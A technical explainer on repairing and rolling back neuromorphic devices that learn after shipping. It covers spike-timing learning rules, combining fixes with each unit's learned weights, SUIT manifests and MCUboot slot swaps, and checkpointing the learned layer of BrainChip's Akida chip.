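# Over-the-air fixes and rollback for neuromorphic devices that learn on the chip

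## How neuromorphic devices learn after they ship, and what a fix has to change

A neuromorphic chip is a processor built from artificial neurons and the connections between them, called synapses. The neurons usually communicate by brief pulses called spikes. On some of these chips, the synapses keep changing during use in response to data from the device's sensors. This process, called on-chip learning, lets a heart monitor, camera or vibration sensor adapt to its owner or surroundings after it leaves the factory.

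Learning on the chip also makes the device harder to repair. The maker of an ordinary connected product can send every unit the same correction over the air (through a network connection), because all units with the same version number hold the same bits. But a few months after sale, each unit that learns holds a slightly different neural network, which the developer has usually never seen. Many of these units are also offline for long stretches and tend to have little memory to spare for old versions.

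### Spikes, synapses and one learning rule

A spiking neuron keeps a running total of its input, called the membrane potential. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which Schegolev, Bastrakova and colleagues (2024), in *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks*, describe as a frequent choice for hardware, the total V at time step t is

V[t] = λV[t−1] + WX[t] − S[t]V_th

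X[t] is 1 when a spike arrives and 0 otherwise, W is the weight of the synapse it came through, and λ is a number below 1 that makes the total, V, leak away. When V passes the threshold V_th, the neuron fires (S becomes 1) and V drops by V_th. If λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and one spike arrives per step, a weight of 0.4 takes V from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, and the neuron fires on the third spike. With a weight of 0.6, it fires on the second. A network's behavior depends on thousands or millions of such weights, and learning means changing them.

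The best-known rule for doing so on the device is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, which changes a synapse according to the timing of the spikes on either side of it. Bi and Poo (1998), in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, observed the effect in rat brain cells. When the receiving cell fired repeatedly within 20 milliseconds after the sending cell, the synapse grew stronger; when it fired just before, the synapse grew weaker. A common formula makes the change fade with the gap Δt between the two spikes:

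Δw = A·exp(−Δt/τ) if the input spike came first, and Δw = −A·exp(−Δt/τ) if it came second

*Learning structure of sensory inputs with synaptic plasticity leads to interference* uses A = 0.15 and τ = 20 ms. With these values, an input spike 10 ms before the output spike adds about 0.091 to the weight, while one 40 ms before adds only 0.020. An input spike 10 ms after the output spike subtracts 0.091.

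Suppose two units ship with the same weight of 0.5. The input spike leads by 10 ms in one home and lags by 10 ms in the other. After a single pair of spikes, the weights are 0.591 and 0.409, though both units are working as designed. Divergence here means the difference that builds up in this way across a fleet.

Intel's research chip Loihi lets developers program rules of this kind. *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2024) gives the general form: the change in a weight is a sum of terms, each a constant multiplied by variables such as a recent spike or a trace (a fading record of past spikes). The developer ships these constants, so a learning rule can contain a bug like any other code. Developers also can't count on recovering a unit's weights by replaying its input on a computer. *Brian2Loihi* (2021) introduced a software emulator of the first Loihi and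 compared it with the chip on the same STDP rule. Because traces are rounded randomly, the chip and emulator produced slightly different weight changes, though the gap stayed at a constant level over long runs.

Many neuromorphic devices do not learn on the chip. Their developers train the network on ordinary computers and copy the finished weights onto the chip. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes this approach from on-chip learning. Developers can update these devices by sending the new model as an ordinary file.

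### Why the learning happens on the device

The usual reason for learning on the chip is to save power. Covi, Donati and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices*, note that most wearables send their data to a server for processing, which drains the battery and slows the response. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, say that collecting data, retraining the network centrally and sending it out again at intervals is generally too slow and uses too much power for small devices.

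Learning on the chip can also help protect privacy because raw recordings can stay on the device, but *Learning While Inferring* (2026) cautions that on-device processing does not guarantee privacy by itself. The learned weights may still reveal something about what the device sensed, which matters if the developer asks for a copy to find a fault.

Some devices have a poor connection or none. *EdgeSpike* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Yilmaz, 2026) reports on 64 sensors under a railway viaduct that adjusted their first layer of weights without a server. Over seven months, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points with this adjustment and by 2.1 points without it. These figures call for some caution because the paper's energy budget counts a joule as a milliwatt-hour. The sensors also ran their spiking network on ordinary microcontrollers rather than neuromorphic chips.

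Each of these reasons makes a later fix harder. A device that learns locally because it is rarely online will also be late to download a fix, and a developer who never collected the owner's data cannot retrain on it.

### What a unit holds

A fix has to change the right part of the device, which may be the firmware, the base model or what the device has learned since it shipped. The firmware is the program that runs the device, including the code and constants of the learning rule. The base model is the network as the developer shipped it. Often only its last layer learns, and the earlier layers serve as a feature extractor, which turns raw input into signals for the last layer to classify. What the device has learned is stored in its learned weights and, on some chips, in neurons it has added.

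The device also stores learning variables, which are easy to forget because they do not affect its current answers. The network that Hajizada and colleagues designed consists largely of prototype neurons, each of which stores one typical example in its weights. Each neuron also has a score g and a learning rate α = 1/g, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the neuron settles. After a correct answer, the weights w become w + α(x − wy), where x is the input and y measures how closely it matched. For a close match, y = 0.9, a settled neuron with α = 0.05 moves to 0.955w + 0.05x, which changes the stored example only slightly. With α = 1 it moves to 0.1w + x, which almost erases the old example. A backup that kept the weights but reset the scores would therefore appear to work when restored, but the next input could overwrite much of what it restored. The current version on Loihi 2 stores each prototype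 once and does not change it afterwards; the full rule has so far run only in simulation.

The last part is calibration, the settings that compensate for physical differences between chips, so copying them from one chip to another makes no sense. Calibration matters most on analog chips, where the same weights can behave differently from chip to chip.

A unit's "learned state" is everything in it that learning has changed: weights, added neurons, thresholds and learning variables. As Covi and colleagues note, neuromorphic chips typically keep their network in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so the device must hold a copy elsewhere and reload it at startup, which can take tens of minutes for a large network. The viaduct sensors saved their changes to permanent memory every 1,000 classifications. In a power cut, such a unit loses whatever it has learned since the last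 save. If a fix changes only the running network and not the saved copy, the next restart brings the old network back.

### Two kinds of fault and three kinds of rollback

Some faults, such as a base model trained on mislabeled pictures or a firmware bug, are present in every unit when it ships, and the developer can reproduce them on a new one. Other faults develop in a single unit because of what it sensed, as when a door camera learns a neighbor's face as the owner's. A new unit does not have this fault, and correcting the base model does not fix it, because the camera learned it after it shipped.

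The awkward case lies in between. Suppose the developer ships the STDP rule above with A = 1.5 instead of 0.15. Every unit has the same wrong constant, but each learns ten times too fast from its own experience and ends up with different bad weights. A tiny file corrects the constant and stops further damage, but it doesn't repair the weights already learned, and no single file could hold the right values for all units.

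Rollback, the return to an earlier version, can similarly apply to the software, the learned state, or both. A software rollback restores the old firmware or base model and leaves the learned state alone. Small devices often keep the previous software in a spare memory slot for this. But the old software must then work with a learned state that developed under the new version, perhaps in a different format or with neurons the old version has no code for. A rollback of the learned state keeps the current software and restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of what the unit had learned earlier. This suits the door camera, but the camera loses everything useful it has learned since the checkpoint. Rolling both back to a point when they worked together avoids mismatches, but it is possible only if the unit saved a checkpoint before the update, and it loses both the update and everything learned since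 that checkpoint.

### Five treatments

A little notation makes the choices easier to compare. Let w_0 be the weights of the base model, which are the same on every unit, and w_i the weights now in unit i. Then

w_i = w_0 + d_i

where d_i is what unit i has learned. Suppose the fix changes the base model from w_0 to w_1.

| Treatment | Weights afterwards | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | w_1 | The new base model |
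| Add the change | w_1 + d_i | The difference w_1 − w_0 |
| Restore a checkpoint | w_0 + an earlier d_i | A saved copy of the learned state |
| Merge with unit j | w_0 + (d_i + d_j)/2, for a plain average | The other unit's weights or neurons |
| Teach again | w_1 + a newly learned d_i | Examples, or a record of the old network's outputs; time and energy |

Overwriting the weights is the most dependable way to remove a fault in them, but it erases what the device has learned. It is practical for a fleet with bad connections because receiving the same file twice leaves a device with the same weights as receiving it once.

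Adding the change looks like the natural way to keep both the fix and the learning. There are two ways to carry it out, and they cost different amounts of memory. The obvious one is to work out d_i and add it to w_1. But d_i is w_i − w_0, so the unit would have to keep the original w_0 beside the network it is running. The developer can avoid this by sending only the difference:

w_i + (w_1 − w_0) = (w_0 + d_i) + (w_1 − w_0) = w_1 + d_i

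The w_0 terms cancel. Suppose a weight shipped as 0.50 but should have shipped as 0.40, and learning has since raised it to 0.59. The developer sends −0.10, and the weight becomes 0.49, which is the corrected 0.40 plus the learned 0.09. The same file works for every unit, whatever each has learned. It is a delta update, which carries only the differences from a version the unit is assumed to hold, so a unit that missed the previous fix or applies the same file twice ends up with the wrong weights.

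In principle the sum is also easy to reverse. Subtracting w_1 − w_0 removes the fix and keeps everything the unit has learned, including after the fix arrived. On real chips, this fails when the fix pushes a weight past its limit. On the first Loihi a weight must lie between −256 and 254, according to *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing*. If a weight is 250 and the fix adds 20, a chip that cuts off values at the limit stores 254. Subtracting 20 then gives 234 instead of 250, so some of what the unit had learned is lost.

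The remaining treatments also have drawbacks. A checkpoint from before the fix contains w_0, so restoring it brings back the shipped fault unless the unit then reapplies the fix. Averaging two units halves whatever only one of them had learned, which is one reason to look for other ways to combine them. *Federated Few-Shot Learning on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) tried four on a pair of chips. Teaching again requires examples, but if the originals are gone, the old network's answers can replace them, as in *Heirloom* (2026), a system that transfers a phone's learned preferences to a new base model. The old network's mistakes may transfer too, so this is a poor remedy when the learned state is itself the fault.

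### Where the sum breaks down

The algebra depends on weights behaving like ordinary numbers. On BrainChip's Akida chip, on-chip learning makes binary changes to the weights, and one bit can't always hold the sum. Say a weight shipped as 0 and unit i has learned to set it to 1, so d_i = 1. The developer independently finds that it should have shipped as 1, so w_1 − w_0 is also 1. Adding both changes to the shipped weight gives 2, which the weight cannot store. Capping the sum at 1 gives the right answer here, but a later rollback subtracts 1 and leaves 0, which erases what the unit had learned. Treating the fix as an instruction to flip the bit is worse, because it turns the learned 1 into 0 when both the learning and the fix called for 1.

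More precise weights fix the arithmetic, but combining a fix with what the device has learned can still produce behavior that neither change produces alone. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1 and a weight of 0.4 receives one isolated input spike. If learning adds 0.4 to the weight, the neuron stays silent at 0.8. If the fix alone adds 0.4 to the shipped weight, the neuron also stays silent. Together, the two changes raise the weight to 1.2 and the neuron fires, which no test of either change alone would have caught.

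*Model Merging* (2026) cites a result that weight changes can be added together without interfering when each one affects the output only for its own kind of input. Ordinary training of a nonlinear network does not ensure this condition, and the changes interfere with each other.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interference between weight changes in language models. They trained copies of one base model on different tasks, added two of the resulting weight changes to the base, and compared the merged model's output with a prediction based on the separate effects. They expressed the mismatch as a share of how far the merged model had moved from the base. On coding prompts, this share was 6.0 percentage points higher for the combination of code and safety training than for code and math. On math prompts, the difference was 0.1 points. The weights were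 the same in both tests, so how well two changes combine depends on the input. Prompt format also mattered. A gap of 6.9 points on one set of coding prompts shrank to 0.3 when the same prompts came in the format used during training. A developer who checks a patched unit only on inputs like those it learned from could therefore miss the interference.

None of these studies used a neuromorphic chip, but Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the sum w_1 + d_i on a language model in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They treated five snapshots from the training of OLMo 2 7B as successive releases, trained each on math problems, and added the resulting change in weights to the others. The last snapshot alone scored 65.5% on a set of school math problems. Adding the change learned on the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly above the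 75.5% from training the last snapshot directly. Adding the change from a much earlier snapshot lowered the score to 17.3%. Further training raised that score to 78.7%, so a unit may be able to recover from a failed sum if it can still learn from examples.

The likely reason is that a position in a network has no fixed meaning. If two neurons in a layer are swapped, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, even though many weights are now in different positions. Two networks trained separately can therefore do the same job with their neurons in a different order. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) used two image models of the same design that had been trained on different collections of pictures. They trained the first to read house numbers and added the resulting weight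 changes to the second. The second model's accuracy on house numbers fell by 22 percentage points from 46%. When they first reordered the changes to match the second model's neurons, its accuracy rose by 3.6 points instead.

For a fleet, this favors small fixes that continue from w_0 over a base model trained afresh. But a fix can conflict with what a unit has learned even when the two change entirely different weights. If the developer corrects the feature extractor and the unit has learned only in the last layer, every number in the sum is exact, yet the last layer now receives signals it never learned from. Chips that add neurons have another problem, even when their base models are identical. In the design by Hajizada and colleagues, a novel object is assigned to a neuron that has not yet learned anything, so the same neuron may hold a mug in one kitchen and a kettle in another. A correction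 addressed to that neuron by number would change both.

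## How a small device installs and reverses an update: SUIT and MCUboot

A fix has to reach the device and install without leaving it unusable before it can change any weights. SUIT and MCUboot handle this for ordinary firmware. SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) is a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Its documents describe how a small device should receive and check an update. MCUboot is a bootloader, the small program that runs first when a microcontroller restarts and decides which software to start. The consequences for learned weights are inferred from the rules of these two systems, not from trials on neuromorphic devices.

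### From the manifest to the second slot

A vibration sensor on a remote pump might have a 150-kilobyte firmware image, the file that holds its program and base model, and a radio that can download about 20 kilobytes a day. To release an update, the developer puts the new image and a manifest on a server. The manifest is a short signed file that lists which devices the update is for, where to download it and how to install it.

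The sensor checks the server for updates each time it connects. A server can also notify devices of updates, but *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) notes that this works only if the server can reach them. The server records the version each unit reports, so the developer can see which units still need the update.

The sensor downloads the manifest first. It checks the signature, compares the manifest's sequence number with its own and confirms that the manifest lists its vendor and device class. If any check fails, the update ends before the sensor uses energy on the image. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT)* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) gives this reason for making bad updates fail early. A manifest can also contain an expiration time. Without one, a unit that has been offline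 for a year could accept a release that is newer than its own but long out of date. The developer must set the time late enough to allow for slow downloads, and the unit needs a reliable clock.

The image takes eight days to arrive, so an interrupted transfer has to resume where it stopped. The sensor then computes the image's digest and compares it with the one in the manifest. SHA-256, the method every SUIT device must support, produces a 32-byte digest, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest. The signature covers the manifest, which contains the digest, so one signature protects both files.

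The old firmware keeps running from one part of the flash memory, which holds its contents without power, while the device writes the new image to another. MCUboot calls these parts the primary and secondary slots.

The manifest's file format is not yet a finished standard. The SUIT group had submitted it for publication by May 2025, when Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) issued version 34. Version 37, *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), is a draft from June 2026 that expires on 20 December 2026.

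### A trial start and an automatic return

Many small microcontrollers can run firmware only from a fixed address, so the new image has to move to the primary slot before it can start. MCUboot's *Bootloader* describes this process. At the next restart, MCUboot checks the new image's digest and signature. If either check fails, it erases the image and starts the old one. Otherwise it swaps the contents of the two slots block by block. After each move it writes a short record to flash, so if the battery dies halfway, it can finish the swap when power returns.

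The new image then runs on trial. It must mark itself "OK" before the next restart, usually after a self-test, or MCUboot swaps the old image back in. One restart is therefore enough to remove an image that crashes on startup, without a network connection. MCUboot also removes a good update if the power fails before the self-test finishes.

The developer decides what the self-test covers. If it checks only the radio and the sensor's wiring, an image can be confirmed even though its neural network gets every answer wrong. Testing the network is harder when each device has learned something different. After confirmation, MCUboot no longer reverts to the old image automatically, although that image remains in the secondary slot until the next download replaces it.

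Keeping two images takes about 300 kilobytes of memory for this sensor, plus a little working space. Developers can instead configure MCUboot to overwrite the primary slot. This is simpler, but it leaves no old image to return to.

### Learned weights inside the image

If the sensor saves its learned weights over the shipped ones, inside the firmware image, the next delta update fails. In their information model, Moran and colleagues require a delta to specify the digest of the file it applies to. Even if learning has only changed one stored weight from 50 to 51, a single byte out of about 150,000, the digest no longer matches and the sensor rejects the update. The check is useful because a delta applied to the wrong file would probably produce firmware that does not work.

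The previous section described another kind of delta, in which the unit adds w_1 − w_0 to its current weights. This works even if the weights have changed. But the result, w_1 + d_i, differs from unit to unit, so a manifest sent to the whole fleet cannot contain a digest of the result. The unit can check that the correction arrived intact, but not that it was added correctly.

Learned weights inside the image can also stop the sensor from starting. MCUboot can optionally check the image in the primary slot at every restart. With this check on, the sensor works normally as it learns, but the new weights change the image so that it no longer matches its digest. At the next restart, MCUboot hangs instead of starting it. The check takes one to two seconds on a slow processor, so some developers may leave it off or run it only once per image.

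Even with the check off, the automatic return to the old image can fail, because MCUboot always checks an image before copying it into the primary slot. If learning has changed the old image, it fails this check. Under the documented procedure, MCUboot then erases the old image and starts the one in the primary slot, which just failed its trial.

A full image avoids the problem with deltas because it does not depend on the old file. But it replaces the learned weights with the shipped ones.

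### Learned weights in a region of their own

The obvious remedy is to store the learned state outside both slots. MCUboot divides flash into areas that a device can erase separately, so the device can replace the firmware without affecting the learned state. The image keeps w_0 exactly as the developer shipped it, so deltas match, the start-up check passes, and the device can restore the old image.

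The learned state has to be stored outside the image's slot. Moran and colleagues recommend that the digest of a fixed-size slot cover its unused space too, so the learned state cannot go in the gap after the image. Flash also wears out, and one example in the MCUboot documentation assumes a limit of 10,000 erasures. A sensor that saved its learned state to the same block every hour would reach this limit in about 14 months, so the developer has to spread the saves over several blocks.

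The update now installs, but nothing in the process checks that the old learned state works with the new software. Suppose the old firmware stores a weight of 0.59 as the number 59, in hundredths. The new firmware uses steps of 1/128 for more precision, so it reads the same 59 as 0.46. The example neuron from the previous section, with a threshold of 1 and a leak of 0.9, fires on the second input spike in a row when the weight is 0.59, but on the third when it is 0.46. The firmware's digest is correct, the sensor starts without an error and a basic self-test passes, yet every learned weight is too small.

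The developer can have the new firmware convert the old weights when it first starts. A weight stored as 59, or 0.59 on the old scale, is multiplied by 1.28 and rounded to 76, or 0.594 on the new scale. But if the new firmware overwrites the old weights and then fails its trial, MCUboot restores only the old firmware, which reads 76 as 0.76 instead of 0.59.

A safer method keeps the original learned state unchanged until the new firmware has marked itself as confirmed, and uses a converted copy during the trial. If the trial fails, the old firmware can still read the original. The device needs room for both copies, which may be easy if only one layer learns but impossible if the whole network does. Rolling back also discards anything learned during the trial, so the new firmware should confirm quickly or pause learning until it has.

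### Units that skip releases

A unit that is often offline may miss several releases. With five releases, a unit on release 1 could move to any of four later ones, a unit on release 2 to any of three, and so on, which gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 possible forward jumps. For n releases the number is n(n − 1)/2, so twenty releases give 190. If every unit always updates to the newest release, only the four jumps to release 5 are in use once it is out, but all ten can occur over the life of the product because units connect at different times.

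The developer can serve these jumps with full images, with a delta for each jump or with a chain of deltas between neighboring releases. Assume that a delta between neighbors is 15 kilobytes and a direct delta from release 1 to release 5 is 40. For the pump sensor, the choices compare as follows:

| Method | Files to keep for the fleet | Download from release 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 1 (the newest) | 150 KB, 8 days |
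| One delta per jump | 10 | 40 KB, 2 days |
| Chain of deltas | 4 | 60 KB, 3 days |

A chain of deltas needs few files but has more places to fail, because the sensor must install the deltas in order and each one needs the exact result of the one before. Once a unit is ten releases behind, the chain is as large as the full image.

The manifest format has a command called Try Each, which works through a list of alternatives until one succeeds. A developer could list a delta for each earlier release, with a digest check before each, and put the full image last for units that match none. This suits a fleet with many versions, but it is dangerous if the learned weights are inside the image. Learning changes the image's digest, so every check fails and the unit successfully installs the full image, erasing everything it has learned.

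The learned state may need conversion even if it is in its own region. Suppose only release 3 changed the learned state's format. Six of the ten jumps cross that change, those from release 1 or 2 to release 3, 4 or 5. Release 5 must still contain the converter written for release 3, or units on releases 1 and 2 must stop at an intermediate release that has it. If every release changes the format, release 5 needs four converters in a row to accept a unit from release 1. Some changes, such as a new feature extractor, have no simple converter, and the unit may have to learn again from examples.

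Skipping releases can also lead to different weights when a fix adds a difference to the existing weights. Suppose one release adds 20 to a weight and the next subtracts 20. If the weight is close to its maximum, a unit that installs both releases ends up with a lower weight than it had before, as in the earlier Loihi example. If a unit skips directly to the later release, the combined difference is zero and its weight does not change. The two units then report the same version but have different weights, even if they had learned exactly the same things before the updates.

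### Counters against older firmware

Old firmware may contain security holes that attackers know about, so each SUIT manifest has a sequence number, and a device must reject any manifest with a lower number than its current one. This also blocks the simplest kind of rollback, which is to resend the manifest of an earlier release. For example, if release 5 turns out to be faulty, a device running it will reject the manifest for release 4 because that manifest has a lower sequence number.

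The solution is to write a new manifest, number 6, that points to the old image, which does not have to change. Moran and colleagues explicitly allow this because the number gives the order of the manifests, not the firmware version.

MCUboot can also compare the version numbers of the images themselves. In that case the developer has to reissue the old code as release 6. The version number is in the image's header, which the digest covers, so release 6 has a different digest from release 4 even if the code is identical. A delta made for release 4 will not install on it. If release 5 introduced a new format for learned state, release 6 goes back to the old one, and a later release that infers the format from the version number will get the wrong one. The learned state should therefore have its own format number.

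MCUboot's documentation is inconsistent about when this comparison is available. The design document limits it to updates that overwrite the old image, but the release notes also list it for swaps from version 1.10.0.

A security counter, which the device keeps in protected memory, is more flexible. The developer raises it only when a release closes a serious security hole. If releases 1 to 3 have counter 1 and releases 4 and 5 have counter 2, a device on release 5 can return to release 4 but not to release 3. The developer can therefore reverse a release that contains a harmless mistake without reissuing the older one.

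None of these counters covers the learned state. If a unit rolls its code back from release 5 to release 4, it needs either a converter that can convert that state back or a checkpoint from before the update. The counters also don't stop a unit from loading an old checkpoint that contains a fault the developer has since corrected.

### What a manifest can express about learned state

The manifest format could handle more than a typical firmware update requires. In the 2026 draft, Moran and colleagues define a component as a unit of code or data that an update can target, so a developer could list the firmware, the base model and the learned state as separate components. The manifest itself can also carry very small changes, which could include the corrected learning constant from the previous section if the firmware stores it as a setting.

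For an update that changes the format of the learned state, the draft's commands would allow a sequence like this:

1. Check that the learned state has the expected class ID, a label that the developer changes with each new format.
2. Copy the learned state to another component as a checkpoint.
3. Fetch the new firmware and check its digest.
4. Run a small program that converts the learned state.

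The class ID in step 1 substitutes for a version check, which the draft's conditions do not include, although the information model requires a way to list the firmware versions an update applies to. For operating systems, Moran and colleagues suggest changing the class ID whenever an interface changes. A separate draft, *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026), adds finer control over how updates reach devices and install.

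The sequence has no final step that checks the converted weights. SUIT requires an update to end either in an error or in a state that the device can check against known digests. It also requires the same manifest to produce the same state on every device, though it allows for devices that start from different slots. Firmware and the base model can meet these requirements, but learned state cannot, because the developer has never seen it and it is supposed to differ between units.

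The draft allows a manifest for a single device. In principle, each unit could report the digest of its learned state, and the developer could prepare a manifest to match. But a fleet of 10,000 units would need 10,000 manifests, and each would be out of date as soon as its unit saved newly learned state.

It is more practical for the unit to check its own learned state. The developer can define custom conditions, for example that the format number is 2, that the file has the right length and that it matches a digest the unit computed at its last save. These checks would catch a damaged or incompatible file, but not a network that has learned the wrong thing. The firmware must support a custom condition before a manifest can use it. A device must treat any condition it doesn't recognize as a failure, so a unit that has been offline since before the developer added the condition will refuse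 the update. It first needs an intermediate release whose manifest uses only the standard conditions.

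## One learned layer on a fixed network: BrainChip's Akida AKD1000

BrainChip's AKD1000 neuromorphic chip can learn new classes after it ships, but only in the last layer of its network. The developer trains the earlier layers beforehand, and they stay fixed as a feature extractor. Each unit therefore stores the little it learns in a known place, which should make it easier to repair. BrainChip documents how the chip learns and how software controls it, but not how to repair a fleet, so the repairs below are inferences.

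The feature extractor turns each input into a row of bits, and each neuron in the last layer connects to a fixed number of them. A neuron's score is the number of its connected bits that are 1, and the neuron with the highest score determines the class. According to BrainChip's *Akida user guide*, both the inputs and the weights of this layer must be 1-bit. Because the number of connections is fixed, learning can only change which bits a neuron connects to.

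Each class has several neurons because each neuron stores only one typical pattern, and examples of a class can differ a lot. For example, people pronounce "stop" in different ways. When the device learns from a labeled example, only the neurons of that class may change. Each neuron also has a plasticity, which sets how easily its connections change and never increases. By default, it starts at 1 and falls with each learning step to a minimum of 0.1.

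### Three new words from twelve recordings

BrainChip's *Akida edge learning for keyword spotting* gives an example in which a user adds three commands to a voice recognition system. The original network recognizes 32 words and silence, for a total of 33 classes. It receives each recording as a 49-by-10 grid of numbers that describe the sound over time, which its feature extractor reduces to 64 values.

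This network classified 91.73% of the test recordings correctly, but its last layer could not learn on the chip because its weights were not 1-bit. BrainChip replaced that layer with a 1-bit layer of 15 neurons per class, or 495 in all. An average recording turned on about 22 of the 64 bits, so BrainChip gave each neuron 26 connections, about 1.2 times that number. It trained the new layer on the same recordings, and accuracy fell to 88.80%, or roughly 275 more errors on about 9,400 test recordings. The new layer has coarser weights and a different learning rule, and BrainChip did not test the two changes separately.

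BrainChip then added 45 neurons for "backward," "follow" and "forward." One speaker supplied four recordings of each word, and BrainChip made 40 versions of every recording by shifting it in time and adding background noise. Learning from these 480 samples took 0.19 seconds on an ordinary computer running Akida's software backend, not on the chip. The network then recognized all 19 test recordings of the new words. But the test recordings came from the same speaker, and a network with a true accuracy of 85% would get all 19 right about one time in 22.

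Accuracy on the original 33 classes fell from 88.80% to 88.40%, or about 38 more errors. The old neurons had not changed, so each added error must have come from a new neuron outscoring the correct old one. If the host (the processor that controls the chip) ignored the 45 new neurons, it would recover all its old answers. This rollback needs no checkpoint, but it works only if later learning has not changed the original neurons.

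### Controls for a repair

BrainChip's *Akida runtime API* describes the chip's Python interface. Several of the interface's functions correspond to steps in a repair. Here, a "program" is the file that sets up the chip to run a network, not the code that runs on the host.

| Function | What it does | Use in a repair |
|---|---|---|
| `program` | Loads a network onto the chip or reads back the current one | Replace the whole network |
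| `unprogram` | Clears the chip | Withdraw a network that is unsafe to run |
| `learn_enabled` | Turns learning on or off | Prevent further damage until a fix arrives |
| `learn_mem` | Reads or writes the learned layer's memory | Save or restore a checkpoint |
| `add_classes` | Adds neurons and keeps the existing ones | Make room for a missing word |
| `set_variable` | Writes the weights of one layer | Correct particular neurons |

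Both `add_classes` and `set_variable` belong to the model on the host, and the host then maps that model onto the chip. The interface has no function for removing a single class.

Python suits a host such as the Raspberry Pi 5, the small Linux computer that controlled each chip in *Federated Few-Shot Learning on Neuromorphic Hardware*. Many cheaper products use a microcontroller instead, and BrainChip's *Akida Engine* describes a smaller C++ library for these. BrainChip's list of the library's most useful functions includes one for loading a program and several for running it. None clears the chip, turns learning on or off, reads the learned memory or adds a class. The list is not complete, and the Python interface calls C++ code, so functions for these tasks may still exist. A developer should check the library's header files before designing a product around checkpoints. Without an equivalent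 of `learn_mem`, the microcontroller might have no way to save what the chip has learned, and a fix would have to replace the whole network.

The microcontroller also can't generate a program, so the developer has to do that on a PC. The program must match the chip's hardware version, so a fleet with two hardware versions needs two programs for the same fix.

This also means that a microcontroller product would need spare neurons in the program it ships with to learn new words. Edge Impulse's *BrainChip AKD1000*, a guide to preparing models for the chip, has the developer choose the number of additional classes before training. Akida discards any example whose label is beyond the last class.

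### What a checkpoint costs

BrainChip lists the chip's weight memory as SRAM, which loses its contents without power, so the host has to save the learned layer to flash.

With its three new words, the keyword network has 36 × 15 = 540 neurons in the last layer. At 64 bits each, they take 4,320 bytes, of which the new words account for 360. By comparison, the program for the original keyword network takes 88,748 bytes. But software may not pack the weights this tightly. *Federated Few-Shot Learning on Neuromorphic Hardware* reads them out at one byte per weight instead of one bit, which would bring the 540 neurons to 34,560 bytes.

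The buffer that `learn_mem` returns may also hold more than weights. BrainChip says that learning can resume after the host saves and reloads a model, so the saved model probably includes each neuron's plasticity. A checkpoint should keep these values for the same reason it should keep the learning variables described earlier. At four bytes per neuron, they would add 2,160 bytes. The developer should measure the buffer on a real chip before reserving flash for it.

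Microchip's *2.3 Memory* describes a microcontroller with 1 MB of flash, which it can erase in 4 KB (4,096-byte) pages. A packed copy of the layer is slightly too large for one page, so it takes two, while a copy at one byte per weight takes nine. Either way, the pages have room left for the plasticity values and a 40-byte header with a format number, a save number and the digest of the feature extractor.

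If only the new words have changed, the device can save just their 45 neurons. Each record takes 580 bytes, including plasticity and a header. Seven records fit on a page, so the device needs to erase the page only once every seven saves.

The table assumes that the developer reserves 18 pages, or 7% of the flash, and that the device uses them in turn. It also assumes a limit of 10,000 erasures per page, as in the earlier MCUboot example.

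| What the device saves | Copies that fit | Flash life with hourly saves | Flash life with daily saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, one bit per weight | 9 | 10 years | 247 years |
| Whole layer, one byte per weight | 2 | 2.3 years | 55 years |
| New words only, one bit per weight | 126 | 144 years | Over 3,000 years |

With the longest figures, something else will fail before wear matters. Wear is a problem when the device saves hourly at one byte per weight, but packing the bits mostly solves it.

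The number of copies also limits how far back the device can go. Nine hourly copies cover nine hours, so if the owner notices a fault the next day, every copy may already contain it. Saving daily instead extends this to nine days, but the device can then lose up to a day of learning in a power cut.

Saving after each teaching session makes more sense for a device like the one in the keyword example, because nothing changes between sessions. If the owner teaches it something once a week, nine copies cover about two months. The device should also set aside a copy from just before each software update, so that later saves don't replace it.

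### A fix to the host code

A fix to the host code is usually the easiest, because the network and the learned layer can stay as they are. It can still go wrong if the unit learned while the bug was present.

A small mistake in BrainChip's keyword example could lead to such a bug. Classes are numbered from 0, so the original classes are 0 to 32 and the new words are 33, 34 and 35. The code is correct, but a comment above it numbers the first new word 34. If a developer followed the comment both when teaching words and when reading the answers, "backward" would go into class 34 and "follow" into class 35, and both would work. "Forward" would get the number 36, which is out of range, so Akida would discard its examples.

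Correcting only the numbering in the host code would break two words that used to work. When the owner next says "backward," the neurons of class 34 would respond as before, but the corrected code would report "follow." To avoid this, the update also has to move the learned neurons for both words down by one class. The owner still has to teach the device "forward." The developer could easily miss the problem, because a new unit has no learned words and works correctly with just the numbering fix.

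An update to a library in the host code can also make the existing network unusable. Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF Edge AI Library changelog* (2026) reports that version 3.0.0, from September 2026, does not work with models built for version 2, so developers have to retrain their models and export them again. If a device had kept learning after deployment, the newly exported model would not include what the device had learned.

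### A fix to the learned layer

If the shipped neurons for "stop" also respond to "top," the developer can send 15 new ones. At 8 bytes each, they take 120 bytes, and the same update works on every unit because the owners' own words are in other neurons. The host turns learning off, reads the layer, saves a copy, replaces the 15 rows, writes the layer back and turns learning on again. To do this, the host has to know where each neuron is in the `learn_mem` buffer, but BrainChip's interface guide does not give the layout. To reverse the fix, the host puts back the old 15 rows.

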